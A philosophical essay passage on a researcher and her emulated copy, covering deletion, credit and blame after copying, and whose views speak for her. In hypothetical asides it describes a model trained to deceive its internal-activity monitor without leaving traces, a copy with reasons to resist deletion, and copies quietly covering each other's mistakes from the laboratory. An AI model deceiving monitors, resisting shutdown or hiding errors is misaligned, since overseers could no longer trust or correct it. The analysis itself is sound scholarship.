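Parfit's Branch-Line Case is closer to the researcher's situation, because the original and the replica are alive at the same time. Parfit imagines that he often travels to Mars by a machine that destroys his body on Earth while recording it, and then builds an exact replica on Mars. One day, a new scanner records him without destroying him but damages his heart, and he learns to expect heart failure within a few days. He speaks by video to the replica, who promises to look after his wife and children and finish the book he is writing. The replica can finish it as well as he could, since it has all his drafts and intentions. Parfit admits that this consoles him only a little.

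Parfit (1987) concluded that, for a dying man, having a replica is about as good as ordinary survival. This conclusion does not depend on the replica being the same person as the dying man, which Parfit thought fairly clearly false. He accepted that most people would see the man's prospect as nearly as bad as ordinary death, and that the case was one of the hardest for his view.

To support the conclusion, Parfit described a sleeping pill that erases memories of the period just before sleep. Someone who has taken it may lie awake for half an hour that he will never remember. If he solves a problem then, he has to write himself a note, as he would to another person. Parfit had taken such pills, and he once found such a note under his razor. The man lying awake is cut off from the person who will wake up tomorrow, much as the dying man is cut off from his replica, but he has no reason to think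 he is about to die.

The dying man's life also overlaps with his replica's, which does not happen with the pill. To address this overlap, Parfit imagined dividing his mind for ten minutes during an exam to try two solutions at once, with each half unaware of the other's thoughts. Neither half would be in a tragic position.

Both comparisons involve short periods, and Parfit agreed that a long overlap would make a difference. If the replica had lived its own life for forty years, he wrote, its survival would be better for the dying man than ordinary death but not nearly as good as ordinary survival. He did not say how long the overlap must be to make this difference. His examples of a short overlap vary between printings. One has ten minutes or ten seconds, while the passage quoted in Velleman's *Persons in Prospect* (2015) has ten days or ten minutes.

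Velleman thinks Parfit is wrong even about a short overlap. Parfit admitted that it is hard to look forward to a replica's life after the split, because one's concern has to go back to the split and then forward along the other branch. He thought this difficulty was unsurprising and no objection to his view, but Velleman thinks it reveals what is missing.

When someone looks forward to an outing with her grandchildren, she stores the thought in memory, and it can come back to her on the day. Whoever has the thought then will take its "I" to mean herself, without needing to work out whom it meant, and will feel the hope fulfilled. Velleman compares the thought to a message in a bottle, in which "you" means whoever finds it. He says that people linked by memory in this way are on "first-personal terms". The dying man and the replica each have such a link to the man who pressed the button that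 morning, but not to each other. Even if the replica finishes the book, nobody will experience this as fulfilling the hopes the dying man has now.

Parfit and Velleman would both allow the researcher, on the day before copying, to anticipate both of the lives that will follow. They differ about the day after. Parfit would ask how much the original and the emulation still have in common, while Velleman would ask whether either can inherit the other's new thoughts, which neither can, however similar they remain.

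The sleeping pill case is a problem for Velleman, though. Thoughts from the lost half hour never reach the next day either, so his test seems to imply that the man lying awake should dread falling asleep. Most people would probably not mind much. Parfit's view seems more convincing when only half an hour is lost, but he does not claim the same holds after decades.

### When the copy is the one to be ended

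In the researcher's case, the roles are reversed, because the copy is about to end and the original is offering to carry on. If the laboratory stops the copy a minute after starting it, Parfit's reasoning supports the original. She remembers everything the copy remembers except that minute, so it would lose less than someone who had taken the sleeping pill. The copy would have good reason to accept what she says, even if it found it hard to feel that she was right.

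Her reply becomes weaker the longer the copy lives, because shutting the copy down would erase what it has lived through. The time that matters most is the time the copy itself experiences, which builds up quickly when the copy runs at high speed.

| What the copy has lived through | Calendar time at 10 times human speed | Calendar time at 1,000 times | Parfit's verdict on an overlap of this length |
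|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1 minute | 0.6 seconds | About as good as ordinary survival |
| 10 days | 1 day | 14 minutes | The same, in the wording Velleman quotes |
| 10 months | 1 month | 7 hours | None |
| 40 years | 4 years | 15 days | Better than death, but not nearly as good as survival |

In the running example, the copy takes one day to reach the longest overlap that Parfit counted as short. When the laboratory asks for the original's report, the copy is in the range for which he gave no verdict. At the thousandfold speed Salamon imagined, it would reach forty years in about two weeks. A reasonable consolation could therefore become nearly worthless between the day the laboratory called a meeting and the day it was held.

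The copy's experiences during those ten months also matter. Parfit's replica could promise to finish the dying man's book because it had his drafts and intentions. The original has none of the intentions that the copy has formed since day 0, and she may be unable to follow its mathematics. She could keep its notes, which might satisfy a copy that cared only about the research. But the copy may also have changed its mind about what is worth working on, or formed friendships with colleagues that she cannot continue because she was never part of them.

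Replacing the copy with a newer scan would not save the old copy's ten months of memories. The new copy would remember the original's last month instead. The laboratory might still feel that it had kept the researcher running. Bernard Williams suggested describing many replicas of one woman as tokens of a single person-type, much as many volumes may be copies of one novel. The laboratory can get what it needs from any good token of the type, but the copy's wish concerns this particular token, so a new one would not fulfil it.

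Saving the copy's current state and restarting it later would be very different from deleting it. The restarted copy would remember the ten months and could take up its old hopes as its own, which preserves what matters by either Parfit's test or Velleman's. Restarting the copy from its state on day 0, as Salamon's proposal might involve, would lose the same ten months as deletion. If storage is cheap, a laboratory that only wants its computers back has little reason to delete the latest state.

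Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that backups would not resolve the ethical problem of deleting emulations. They imagine a company that creates an emulation called Emma and deletes many versions of her while trying to make her safe. Saving these versions would at best reduce the risk of wrongful destruction, and it would create more minds that the company may have wronged by making them. It is also unclear when the company should save a version, or how it could ensure that nobody eventually destroys the files.

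Bradley and Saad base their case against deletion on ordinary moral judgement. They accept that a person may survive a split or the loss of memories, but argue that wholesale deletion leaves nothing of them. Destroying a person usually seriously wrongs them unless there is a special justification, such as self-defence. Bradley and Saad doubt that the company can claim self-defence against versions of Emma that pose no immediate threat, and they compare deleting these versions to assassinating innocent scientists for abilities the scientists might one day misuse. The company also created whatever danger the versions pose.

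The researcher's copy has a living original, who might argue that a very large part of the copy would survive in her after deletion. No living person could say this to Emma, who is a composite built from scans of thousands of people. The argument is fair for the copy's memories up to day 0, but it does not cover the ten months since then or the future the copy would have had. On some standard accounts, death is bad because of what it takes away, and Bradley and Saad point out that a digital mind able to live indefinitely might lose more than a human does. The original's future cannot make up for this loss, because she will have the same years ahead whether or not the laboratory deletes the copy.

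All this assumes that the copy has interests. Bradley and Saad think we should give a system moral consideration if there is a non-negligible chance that it deserves it, and they extend their argument from emulations to advanced successors of today's AI models. Their argument could also cover a trained imitation, although that case is more disputed. If the imitation has no experiences or interests, deleting it wrongs nobody.

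### Why the original is a poor judge

The copy and the laboratory have several reasons not to take this argument on the original's word, though it could be sound even if she stands to gain from it. In Parfit's story, the man dies of a damaged heart and his replica has no say in it, whereas the original's report may be why the laboratory deletes the copy. If the copy is deleted, she no longer has to share her position, her name or the credit for future work. She also knows least about what would be lost. She can describe in detail who the copy was on day 0, but that part of the copy survives in her anyway.

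One way to test her sincerity is to ask whether she would accept the same consolation herself. The copy remembers her life up to day 0, so by Parfit's reasoning she could survive in it too. Suppose the laboratory could keep only one of them and chose the copy because it works faster. She would lose one month of experience, whereas the copy would lose ten if it were shut down instead. If psychological continuity is what matters, she has more reason to accept the consolation than the copy does.

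She would almost certainly refuse, and that would not necessarily make her a hypocrite. She might have children who need a parent with a body, or she might hold the biological view and believe that nothing of her would survive in a computer. Neither reason is based on psychological continuity, so she cannot rely on continuity alone when the copy's existence is at stake. If she holds the biological view, she should not tell the copy that it survives in her.

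Even if the copy says it is content to be deleted, that does not settle the matter. Bradley and Saad argue that consent to a serious harm needs stronger evidence when the harm is mainly for someone else's benefit. Doctors, for example, need stronger evidence of consent from a person who offers a kidney to a stranger than from a patient who agrees to routine treatment. The evidence should be stronger still when those who want the consent have shaped the mind that gives it, because a laboratory that can edit or restart a copy until it agrees learns little from its agreement.

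The dispute also affects what each of them will tell the laboratory about how far they have diverged. The original may say that the copy has drifted too far from her to be trusted, to justify the shutdown, and that it is still close enough to survive in her, to make the shutdown seem harmless. Both could be true, since a small change in honesty might make a copy dangerous while leaving most of its memory and character intact. But one claim relies on difference and the other on similarity, so the laboratory should ask her to specify what has changed. The copy also has conflicting incentives. It has reason to emphasise how much it has lived through since day 0 if it wants to save its life, but to insist that it has hardly changed if it wants to keep its job.

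## Who gets the credit and the blame for the copy's work?

By the end of the month the copy has a substantial result, and the laboratory wants to publish it. The result builds on papers the researcher published before day 0 and completes a project she had already started. It also contains ideas the copy had later. The original and the copy do not have the same claim to each of these contributions. They may have to share blame as well as credit, for example if she altered a figure in one of the old papers or if the new proof has a gap.

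### Responsibility after a split

Philosophers widely agree that people can be responsible only for what they themselves did. David Shoemaker points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) that this holds even for parents and accomplices, since we blame the parent for poor parenting and the accomplice for the help he gave.

Shoemaker then describes a man who robs a bank and divides into two people. Both remember the theft, still feel the thrill of the getaway and intend to spend the money. Shoemaker thinks it is wrong to conclude that neither is responsible, which would let the robber escape blame by dividing. But that conclusion follows if responsibility requires identity and neither of them is identical to the robber.

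Lewis's theory would avoid it, because on his view two people robbed the bank while sharing one body. But then the number of people in the getaway car depends on whether the driver later divides. Mark Walker also rejects Lewis's theory in *Branching Is Not a Bug; It’s a Feature* (2020), which discusses uploads. He argues that any account of identity that rules out splitting is deeply problematic, especially for criminal punishment. His own account allows for splitting by using the type-token distinction that Williams applied to replicas.

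The alternative is to give up the identity requirement. Responsibility might instead follow psychological continuity, which would make both men responsible because both inherited the robber's mind. Shoemaker's counterexample is Johann, an immoral man whom a brain tumour gradually turns into the very different Sebastian. Each stage is continuous with the one before, but most of us would not blame Sebastian for what Johann did. Shoemaker therefore suggests looking for an account of what makes an act one's own that doesn't rely on identity. Roughly, an act would still be someone's own if she kept the central part of her character that led to it, whatever else about her had changed.

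Applied to the researcher, the accounts give these results:

| Work | Responsibility requires identity | Responsibility follows continuity | Responsibility follows ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished before day 0 | The original, nobody or both, depending on the theory of identity | Both | Both, as long as each keeps the character the work came from |
| Begun before day 0, finished by the copy | The copy for the finish; the start depends on the theory of identity | Both for the start, the copy for the finish | Both for the start, on the same condition; the copy for the finish |
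| Begun by the copy after day 0 | The copy | The copy | The copy |

Whether the copy is to blame for the touched-up figure depends on which account we choose. If only the original has ever been the researcher, the copy remembers altering the figure but has done nothing wrong. If responsibility follows continuity or ownership, the copy is as guilty as the original, and cannot excuse itself by saying that it did not exist at the time.

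If the copy finishes a shared project, it has the better claim to credit. On the continuity view, it can claim the whole project because it inherited the start and did the rest, while the original can claim only the start. Unlike Parfit's dying man, who needed a replica to finish his book, she could have finished the project herself.

She might reply that the copy's claim to the start weakens as it changes. Parfit (1982), in *Personal Identity and Rationality*, argued that it can be rational to care less about one's distant future because psychological connections weaken over time. One could extend this argument from concern to credit, but it would not help her soon, because Parfit thought the connections might be no weaker over five years than over five minutes, though they would be weaker over fifty years. The copy would live through five years in six months, and through fifty years in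 five years.

Work that the copy begins after day 0 seems to belong to the copy alone. If the copy hides a flaw in a proof, the original has not hidden it, even if she shares the weakness of character that led the copy to do so. Sharing a temperament with his identical twin does not make a man guilty of the twin's robbery. But the original might still bear some responsibility. In *Time slice agency and moral responsibility* (2015), Jeff Sebo argues that people can be morally responsible for an act they did not perform, for instance because they were complicit in it or are liable for it. The researcher agreed to the copying, and the laboratory may have trusted the copy because she vouched for it.

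### Can two people each have all the credit?

If both the original and the copy deserve credit for the old papers, it is unclear whether each deserves all of it or half. Philosophers have discussed the same question about punishment. In *Does Division Multiply Desert?*, Pummer (2014) imagines that he murdered an old woman for cutting in front of him at a grocery store. He sincerely repents within a week, then divides into two men, Lefty and Righty, as in Parfit's My Division.

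Suppose the murder deserves an amount of punishment X. If only Lefty or only Righty had survived, he would deserve X. How much a man deserves surely can't depend on whether somebody else exists, so when both survive, each deserves X and the total is 2X. But it also seems that the total can't go up merely because a person divided. Pummer uses this conflict to challenge the idea that wrongdoers deserve to suffer even when punishing them helps nobody.

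Defenders of that idea have replied. *There’s No Need to Rethink Desert* claims that nobody holds the principle as Pummer words it, and that the correct wording produces no contradiction. Noonan (2025), in *No reason to doubt desert*, rejects one of Pummer's further premises.

Dividing the punishment has a practical drawback, since a criminal could cut his sentence to a fiftieth by making fifty copies of himself. Similarly, if every copy received the full reward for work done before the copying, a scientist could turn one prize into fifty. An institution that wanted to discourage both practices would hold each successor fully to blame for misconduct before the copying and make the successors share any prizes for earlier work.

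That policy looks less unfair to the successors once we separate the credit that can be shared from the credit that can't. The original and the copy can both truthfully say that they remember proving a theorem, and colleagues can admire both without admiring either less. But prize money, professorships and first authorship are limited. Pummer's assumption that other people's existence makes no difference is also much less plausible for recognition than for guilt, because how much recognition a scientist gets has always depended on whether someone else made the same discovery, and when.

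### Priority and the cost of coming second

Scientists publish their findings for anyone to use. In 1957 the sociologist Robert Merton wrote that the only property right they keep is "the recognition by others of the scientist's distinctive part" in producing the result, so they compete to be first. They often make the same discovery independently, and Merton later collected 264 cases. A researcher and their emulation, with the same training, notes and half-finished idea, would presumably do so even more often, and it would be hard to say what was distinctive about either one's part.

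Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured what a team loses when a rival publishes first. They studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals require these scientists to upload each structure to a public database before publication, and the database keeps it hidden for some months, usually until the paper appears. Between 1999 and 2017, Hill and Stein found 1,611 races in which two or more teams had uploaded the same structure before any of them could see a rival's. These races involved about 5% of all projects. The losers had already done the work, so comparing them with the winners isolates the value of being first fairly well. The outcome was hard to predict from a team's experience or prestige, though it was not random.

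Losing teams were penalized less than one might expect. The second team's paper was 2.6% less likely to be published, and it received 21% fewer citations. The journal accounted for most of the citation gap, which fell to 4% when Hill and Stein controlled for where the papers appeared. The losing paper received 44% of the two papers' combined citations. The damage to careers lasted longer. Scientists on losing teams received 20% fewer citations to their later work (34% fewer for novices and 16% fewer for veterans).

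Scientists overestimate both the risk of being scooped and the credit they would lose. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, who put the chance that a rival would beat them between submission and publication at 27%, when it was about 3%. They expected the loser to get 59% fewer citations than the winner. "They think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not," Hill said in Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science*. This fear could matter more than the actual loss of credit. In the invented example of plans X and Y, the original would choose the better plan if she expected the copy's lead to give it 56% of the credit, as the citation data imply, but the worse plan if she expected it to get 71%, as the biologists' forecast implies.

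Suppose that on day 1 the original and the copy both return to the project they remember starting. If it needs another year of thought, the copy will finish in about five weeks. The original can keep up only if the project depends on something that runs at ordinary speed, such as a laboratory experiment or a queue for computing time. She knows that she is in a race, whereas most of the losing biologists found out near the end. Her best course is probably to do what teams did when a rival published before they had uploaded their own structure. Those teams took 1.4 years longer to finish than teams beaten after uploading, but they used the winner's findings and shifted their papers towards questions the winner had not covered.

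If she races anyway, the laboratory may be the main loser. In Hill and Stein's model in *Race to the Bottom*, the most promising projects attract the most competitors, so they are the most rushed and the worst done. In the protein data, scientists uploaded structures about two months sooner when competition was strongest. Rushed work would do more harm in the example than a hurried protein structure does, because the laboratory plans to rely on the result to make AI systems safe.

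The figures come from a field where each question has one right answer and a second paper still has some value as confirmation. Questions in alignment research are less clear-cut, so two researchers with the same idea may write quite different papers, which would reduce the competition between them. But readers might see little point in a second paper from nearly the same mind, and cite only the first.

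### One reputation for two people

People get credit and blame for what they have done, but colleagues also use a reputation to predict future work, and they trust a new proof partly because of who wrote it. On day 0, if the copy is faithful, the same predictions apply to both minds because they have the same abilities and faults. Whatever one of them does next is evidence about the other. If the copy publishes a false theorem, colleagues will reasonably wonder whether the original would have made the same mistake, even though she had no part in it. If she plagiarises a student the following year, they will wonder whether the copy has plagiarised too.

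The conduct of the original or the copy becomes weaker evidence about the other as the two diverge, but colleagues can't see how far they have diverged, and many will not try to find out. Papers by both may appear under one name. The two therefore depend on each other's conduct more than business partners do, and neither can leave.

Nobody has been able to observe the resulting incentives, but they are fairly easy to work out. The original and the copy each have a reason to police the other. The original would want to see the copy's papers before they went out, and she might press it to drop a bold conjecture that could embarrass her. The copy might object to her giving a careless interview. Some of this policing would improve the work, but it could also lead either of them to quietly fix the other's mistakes when the laboratory ought to know about them. Such hidden fixes matter once the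 original reviews the copy's research.

When a mistake becomes public, the original and the copy each have a reason to disown the other. The original can truthfully say she didn't do it, but colleagues may want to know whether she would have. To say she wouldn't, she has to claim either that the laboratory made a poor copy or that the copy has changed since. The first claim implies that her good record was never a reason to trust the copy, and the second makes it harder for her to share the credit for its next success. The copy can use the same replies about anything she did after day 0, but not about the touched-up figure, because it remembers making the changes.

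Whether the original and the copy cover for each other or denounce each other probably depends on how likely a mistake is to be discovered. Silence protects both if the mistake is likely to stay hidden, but if it is bound to come out, whoever reports it first looks honest and leaves the other to explain. An original who has said nothing for months may therefore suddenly denounce the copy, and the laboratory should ask what she knew before she spoke up.

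The risk is also uneven. Within two years the copy could produce as much as she had in a twenty-year career, and her reputation would then depend mostly on work she had not done. More copies would make this worse. If the laboratory ran fifty, each with an independent 1% chance per month of making a serious public mistake, the chance of at least one such mistake in any month would be about 40%. Copies of one mind would probably tend to make the same mistakes at the same time, so serious mistakes might happen less often but involve many copies at once.

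The copy and the original may also fight over who keeps the name. Hill and Stein found that when a well-known laboratory beat an obscure one to a result, it received 65% of the two papers' citations. When the obscure laboratory won, it received only 46%. Suppose the copy, which remembers earning the original's reputation, had to publish under a new name and readers treated it as an unknown. On those figures, it could beat the original to a result and still get less than half of the citations.

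### Experiments on personalised AI

The nearest experiments concern language models trained on one person's writing. These models only distantly resemble a trained imitation, and nobody thinks they remember the person's life. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (2024) reports a 2023 study in which Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues asked people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore to judge a character called Robin, who publishes a blog post after skimming it. In different versions of the story, Robin produces the post with an ordinary language model, with one trained on Robin's own earlier writing, or without a language model. The post is either very useful or full of harmful disinformation. The 1,802 participants each read one version and rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100.

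Participants gave Robin more credit for a useful post when the model had learned from Robin's writing. The difference was 14 points in the UK and about 18 in both the United States and Singapore. In China it was only 5 points and could have been chance. In the three countries with usable results for a post written without AI, Robin got 4 to 7 points less for using the personalised model than for writing the post unaided, and none of these gaps was statistically significant. (A programming error spoiled that part of the Singapore survey.)

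Unlike credit, blame for a harmful post did not reliably depend on whether the model behind it was ordinary or personalised. A small gap in China disappeared when the team allowed for participants' experience of language models and attitudes to technology. British participants blamed Robin 11 to 13 points more for using either kind of model than for using none. Earp and colleagues had expected roughly this pattern because they thought a user earns credit through skill and effort, some of which went into the earlier writing, but can deserve full blame just for being careless.

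A later preprint, *Personalizing AI Art Boosts Credit, Not Beauty*, tested for the same effect in pictures. In two studies, 774 people in the UK judged identical paintings. They gave the artist more credit, and thought the artist had a stronger claim to authorship and commercial rights, if they read that the AI system had learned from the artist's own work.

These results suggest that the public would readily credit the original for a paper by a system trained on her work, even if she had only glanced at the paper. She would benefit from this, and the copy would resent it. But the studies were about a person using a tool, whereas the copy would choose its own problems and know what it had done. Robin is also to blame mainly for deciding to publish, and an original who had never seen the copy's paper would not be careless in that way.

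People might judge differently if the system seemed more like a person. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues examined the case of an AI-generated portrait that sold at Christie's for $432,000. They found that people vary in how human-like they consider AI to be, and that these differences correlate with how much responsibility they assign to the system and how they divide credit among the people involved. A copy that spoke in the researcher's voice and recalled her childhood would presumably strike many people as very human. The copy could then get more of the credit, and the original might find it easier to let the copy take the blame.

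### What journals and patent offices would do

Existing rules treat AI systems as tools and would probably treat the copy the same way. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose authorship rules many journals follow, requires an author to contribute substantially to the work, help write or revise the paper, approve the final version and agree to be accountable for the work. In 2023 it added that authors should not list chatbots as authors, because a chatbot cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy and integrity. This reason applies less well to the copy, which could defend its proof line by line, answer critics and publish a correction. But the copy is software owned by a laboratory, and an editor who had to decide quickly would probably refuse to list it.

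The original may not qualify either. If the copy began and finished the work after day 0, her only contribution was the mind that was copied, which the rules do not mention. Reading and approving the paper would not be enough. Applied strictly, the rules would leave the paper with no eligible author. The laboratory would be tempted to print her name anyway, giving her credit for work she did not do and making her answerable for mathematics she may be unable to follow. A shared project is easier, because she can honestly claim the part she did before the copying, but the copy's part would be recognized only in the acknowledgements.

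Copyright has a similar gap. *Digital Doppelgangers* (Methuku and Myakala, 2025), a preprint on AI clones of living people, notes that the US Copyright Office protects only works with a human author, and that no clear policy covers AI systems that act as extensions of a particular person. It also warns that the company running a clone might claim part ownership of the clone.

Patent law gives the original a motive to misremember when she had an idea. A US appeals court held in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) that only a human being can be an inventor, and the UK Supreme Court ruled the same way on British law in 2023. In the United States, the inventor is whoever first had the complete idea in mind, even if others did everything needed to make it work. If the researcher had the idea before day 0, she is the inventor and the laboratory can have its patent, but if the copy had it a week later, the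 invention has no human inventor and the laboratory could lose the patent. She and the laboratory would therefore both gain if she recalled having the idea before day 0. Unless she had written it down, the copy would be the only other witness to what she knew then.

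## Which of them speaks for the person's views?

A patent dispute would depend on what the researcher had thought before day 0, but colleagues will more often want to know what she thinks now. Suppose that two years before the copying, she published an argument that developers can safely use a certain kind of model if they monitor its internal activity, because any attempt to deceive them would leave traces there. Several laboratories rely on the argument, and she is due to present it to a parliamentary committee next week. By the end of the month, the copy has concluded that she was wrong, because training can teach a model to deceive people without leaving those traces. A member of the committee's staff has heard about the copy and asks the laboratory what the researcher's position is.

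He could want any of these:

- a statement that commits the researcher, such as signed testimony, which only someone with the legal power to act in her name can give
- an accurate report of what she believes
- the conclusion she would reach if she had much longer to think about the question

### Signing, reporting and concluding

The original has a much stronger claim to legal power than the copy. She can sign a contract or swear an oath, and a court can punish her for lying under oath. The copy is software that belongs to the laboratory. She might let it answer letters for her, but its authority would come from her, and she could withdraw it. Her legal power doesn't depend on which of them knows more about the argument.

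A system that accurately predicts a person's views may still have no legal power to act for that person. *AI Automatons* (Olteanu, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), a survey of AI systems that imitate people, mentions models of individual US Supreme Court justices that try to predict their future decisions. Even a model that predicted a justice perfectly would have no vote, and if a justice voted in a way that neither the model nor anyone else had predicted, the justice's vote would still count.

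On day 0, a faithful copy can report the researcher's beliefs as well as the original can. After that, both become less reliable about what she believed then, because they forget things and may read their present opinions into the past. The copy probably becomes unreliable sooner, because it has lived through ten months while she has lived through one. It is also a poor source for the original's latest opinions, because it has not experienced her last month.

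The copy could try to keep track of changes in her views. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Wyeth expects an emulation to drift away from its original over time unless someone takes steps to prevent it. He thinks it would have to study her continually to keep a perfect understanding of her goals. A copy running at ten times human speed experiences a full day while she lives through less than two and a half hours, so it would not have much to study, but any time it spent studying her would be time away from its research. A laboratory that only wanted to know what she had thought on day 0 could store the copy's first state and restart it whenever someone asked. Each restart would create another mind that might object to being switched off, which would be hard to justify for a minor question.

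The copy has the better claim to say what the original would conclude after more thought, because it has done the thinking. People often give their later selves this authority. An author who has revised a textbook, for example, usually wants readers to judge her by the new edition. But the author made the revisions herself, so the copy can claim the same authority only if it changed its mind in a way the original would accept.

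### Why did the copy change its mind?

The copy may have learned something that would have made the researcher give up her argument on day 0. For example, it may have trained a small model that deceived its monitor. It may instead have drifted. After months of studying failed safety measures, it may demand more certainty than she ever did, and so reject the argument on evidence she already had. Or the laboratory may have made an unfaithful copy that never found the argument convincing and had no reason to say so until it returned to the subject.

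If the copy learned something, it can speak for her considered view, and she should agree once she understands the evidence. If it drifted, it speaks only for itself. If it was never faithful, it had no special standing to speak for her even on day 0. It could be right about monitoring in all three cases. The committee mainly needs to know whether the argument is sound, and the copy's reasons matter much more for that than its relation to her.

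The original, however, has to decide what to tell the committee next week, and she may not be able to follow the copy's reasons by then. A rough calculation, with invented numbers, shows what she ought to do. Suppose she was 80% confident in her argument before she heard about the objection. She thinks that if the copy has learned something, the argument has only a 10% chance of being sound. If the copy drifted or was never faithful, she takes its rejection as no evidence either way and stays at 80%. Let p be the probability that it has learned something. Her confidence should then be

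0.1 × p + 0.8 × (1 − p) = 0.8 − 0.7 × p

If p is 60%, her confidence should fall to 38%. If p is above about 43%, her confidence should be below half, and she should stop telling committees that the argument is probably sound, even though nobody has yet shown her the mistake in terms she can follow.

The value of p depends on her opinion of the copy, which the laboratory has asked her to give as its validator. She can keep her public position, and avoid an awkward retraction, by deciding that the copy has probably drifted. The copy has a motive too, since refuting a well-known argument would give it a major result that she had no part in. The laboratory could reduce her conflict of interest by asking her to write down how far she trusts the copy's judgement before she learns which of her papers it has rejected. It could also ask somebody else to estimate p.

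The laboratory could answer the staff member accurately without choosing between the researcher and her copy. It could say that the researcher still defends the argument, that her copy agreed with her until day 0 and now rejects it, and that the copy's reasons are attached. Reporting a single "position of the researcher" would leave out something he needs to know.

### Can the researcher of day 0 overrule them?

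The original might object that this reply gives the copy too much weight. On day 0 they were one person, and that person accepted the argument. The original could claim that she is defending the position of the researcher who agreed to the copying, and that the copy has since moved away from it.

Medical ethicists have long debated how much authority an earlier self should have. The debate concerns advance directives, in which people set out the treatment they want in case they later become unable to decide. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, the prevailing legal view is that doctors should follow the directive if there is one. Otherwise, a surrogate should try to work out what the patient would have chosen, and should fall back on her general good only if too little is known about her wishes.

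The hard cases involve patients whose wishes seem to have changed. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with dementia who is always cheerful. Suppose she made a directive when she was well, refusing any treatment that would prolong her life in this condition, and now has pneumonia that antibiotic pills could cure. *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* explains that Dworkin accepted that withholding the pills may seem cruel, but thought overriding her directive would be crueller because it would compromise her autonomy and dignity.

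Dworkin based this on a distinction between two kinds of interest. Experiential interests concern how a person's life feels, and they can lapse. There is no point in giving a grown woman her childhood dolls if she can no longer enjoy them. People also have critical interests in whether the things they value come about. If a sailor cared about preserving his wooden boat, others can still preserve it for his sake after he dies. Dworkin thought that Margo likewise still has a critical interest in avoiding a life with dementia, although she no longer understands that interest. She cannot replace it with a new one because she has lost the capacity for autonomy, which he defined as the ability to act out of genuine preference, conviction or a sense of self.

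Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, has opposed this view since the 1980s. The encyclopedia attributes two arguments to her. The first is that a decision made today can improve only the present and the future, so serving interests the patient no longer has does no good. The second is that if an illness has changed someone's mind drastically enough, the patient may be a different individual from the one who signed the directive. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives*, Dresser (2018) also appeals to the duty to protect people with disabilities. She wants doctors and families to examine how each choice would affect the patient now and to reject any that would be painful or distressing.

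Dworkin gave the earlier self authority only over someone who can no longer govern her own life. The copy may look like Margo because it has changed more than the original has, but both can govern their lives at least as well as the researcher could on day 0. So on Dworkin's view, the researcher of day 0 cannot overrule either of them, and Dresser would agree for her own reasons. The encyclopedia also describes a proposal by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock that fits the case closely. They argue that if a patient has become a different individual but is still a person, letting the earlier individual run her affairs would violate her rights.

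Their proposal gives a very different result for a copy that is not a person. Buchanan and Brock think that someone who turns into a nonperson keeps "something like a property right" over what remains, much as people can decide what happens to their corpses. If the copy is a trained imitation with no mind, the original could claim similar control over what it says about her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, however, that extending such a right to anything conscious is controversial. The right would therefore be least secure when the laboratory could not tell whether the imitation was conscious, and it might never be able to tell if the imitation was good.

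These philosophers would also disagree about a damaged emulation. An upload that cannot form new memories might still hold the researcher's convictions but be unable to act on them for more than a few minutes. Dworkin's test requires someone to act on her values, so the upload might fail it. Agnieszka Jaworska, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, thinks that still having values is enough, because other people can help someone act on them. On her view, the laboratory would have to listen to what the upload cares about now.

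Dworkin's idea of critical interests applies at least to the researcher's wishes. Suppose on day 0 she cared strongly that nobody should use her name to justify releasing an unsafe model. The laboratory can respect that wish as it can the sailor's, even if the copy has stopped caring about it. But her confidence in the argument was a belief, and an argument doesn't become sound because we honour someone who once accepted it. If her deeper wish was for laboratories to be safe, that wish is a reason to side with whichever successor has the better evidence.

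The original's claim to represent the researcher of day 0 is also flawed. In Margo's case, the earlier and later selves share one body, so the doctors have to favour one of them. Here, the original and the copy are both later selves, and the original is the one who has changed less. Her claim is like a surrogate's, because it rests on a good memory of what someone else wanted, and she also has her own reputation at stake.

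### A simulated person who defines the goal

In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed giving a copy's reflections far more authority than this. He tried to define a precise goal for a powerful AI system without listing everything that people value. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, an essay that criticises the proposal, describes it as starting with a mathematical model of a single human brain and an environment in which the modelled person could reflect for centuries. This person settles on a utility function, which is a rule that scores every possible outcome, and the AI system then adopts it.

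Christiano offered this as the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if a system pursued it without restrictions. He did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

In the monitoring dispute, the copy might be mistaken about what the researcher would conclude. Christiano's simulated person cannot make this mistake, because the AI system's goal is defined as whatever that person decides. But centuries of solitary thought would give the simulated person much more room to diverge from the original than the copy had in ten months. If the simulated person came to hold values that the living original found repellent, the original would have no way to object, because the proposal gives her no part in the process after her brain is modelled.

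The person would also have to express every value as a score for outcomes. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* criticizes the proposal for assuming consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter, and suggests that it does so because this is the easiest kind of ethics to teach a computer. Someone who believes she must keep her promises whatever the outcome might find that belief hard to express as a score. Even centuries of reflection would not remove the difficulty, because the designer chose the scoring format before she began.

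In a later sketch of a similar scheme, Christiano added a check to help keep the person accountable. He imagined real people deliberating in safety, with a question repeated at short intervals about how much of a person's value, from 0% to 100%, would be lost by replacing them with the person they actually became. Multiplying the fractions left at each step shows how much value has survived. With hourly steps, ten months would include about 7,300 of them. A loss of 0.001% per hour would leave about 93% of the value, while a loss of 0.01% per hour would leave only 48%, although nobody would be likely to notice a single loss of that size. Even at the lower rate, almost nothing would be left after a century.

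Christiano thought this way of adding up the losses had many problems, and people surely could not estimate the losses so finely. But the method suggests that a laboratory that had stored the copy's state every week could ask each version to judge the next, instead of asking the original to judge ten months of change at once. The answers might show when the copy gave up the monitoring argument, and whether it did so after an experiment or during a slow change of temperament. Even if each version approved of the next, the researcher of day 0 might be appalled by the last, so the laboratory would have to keep track of the total loss.

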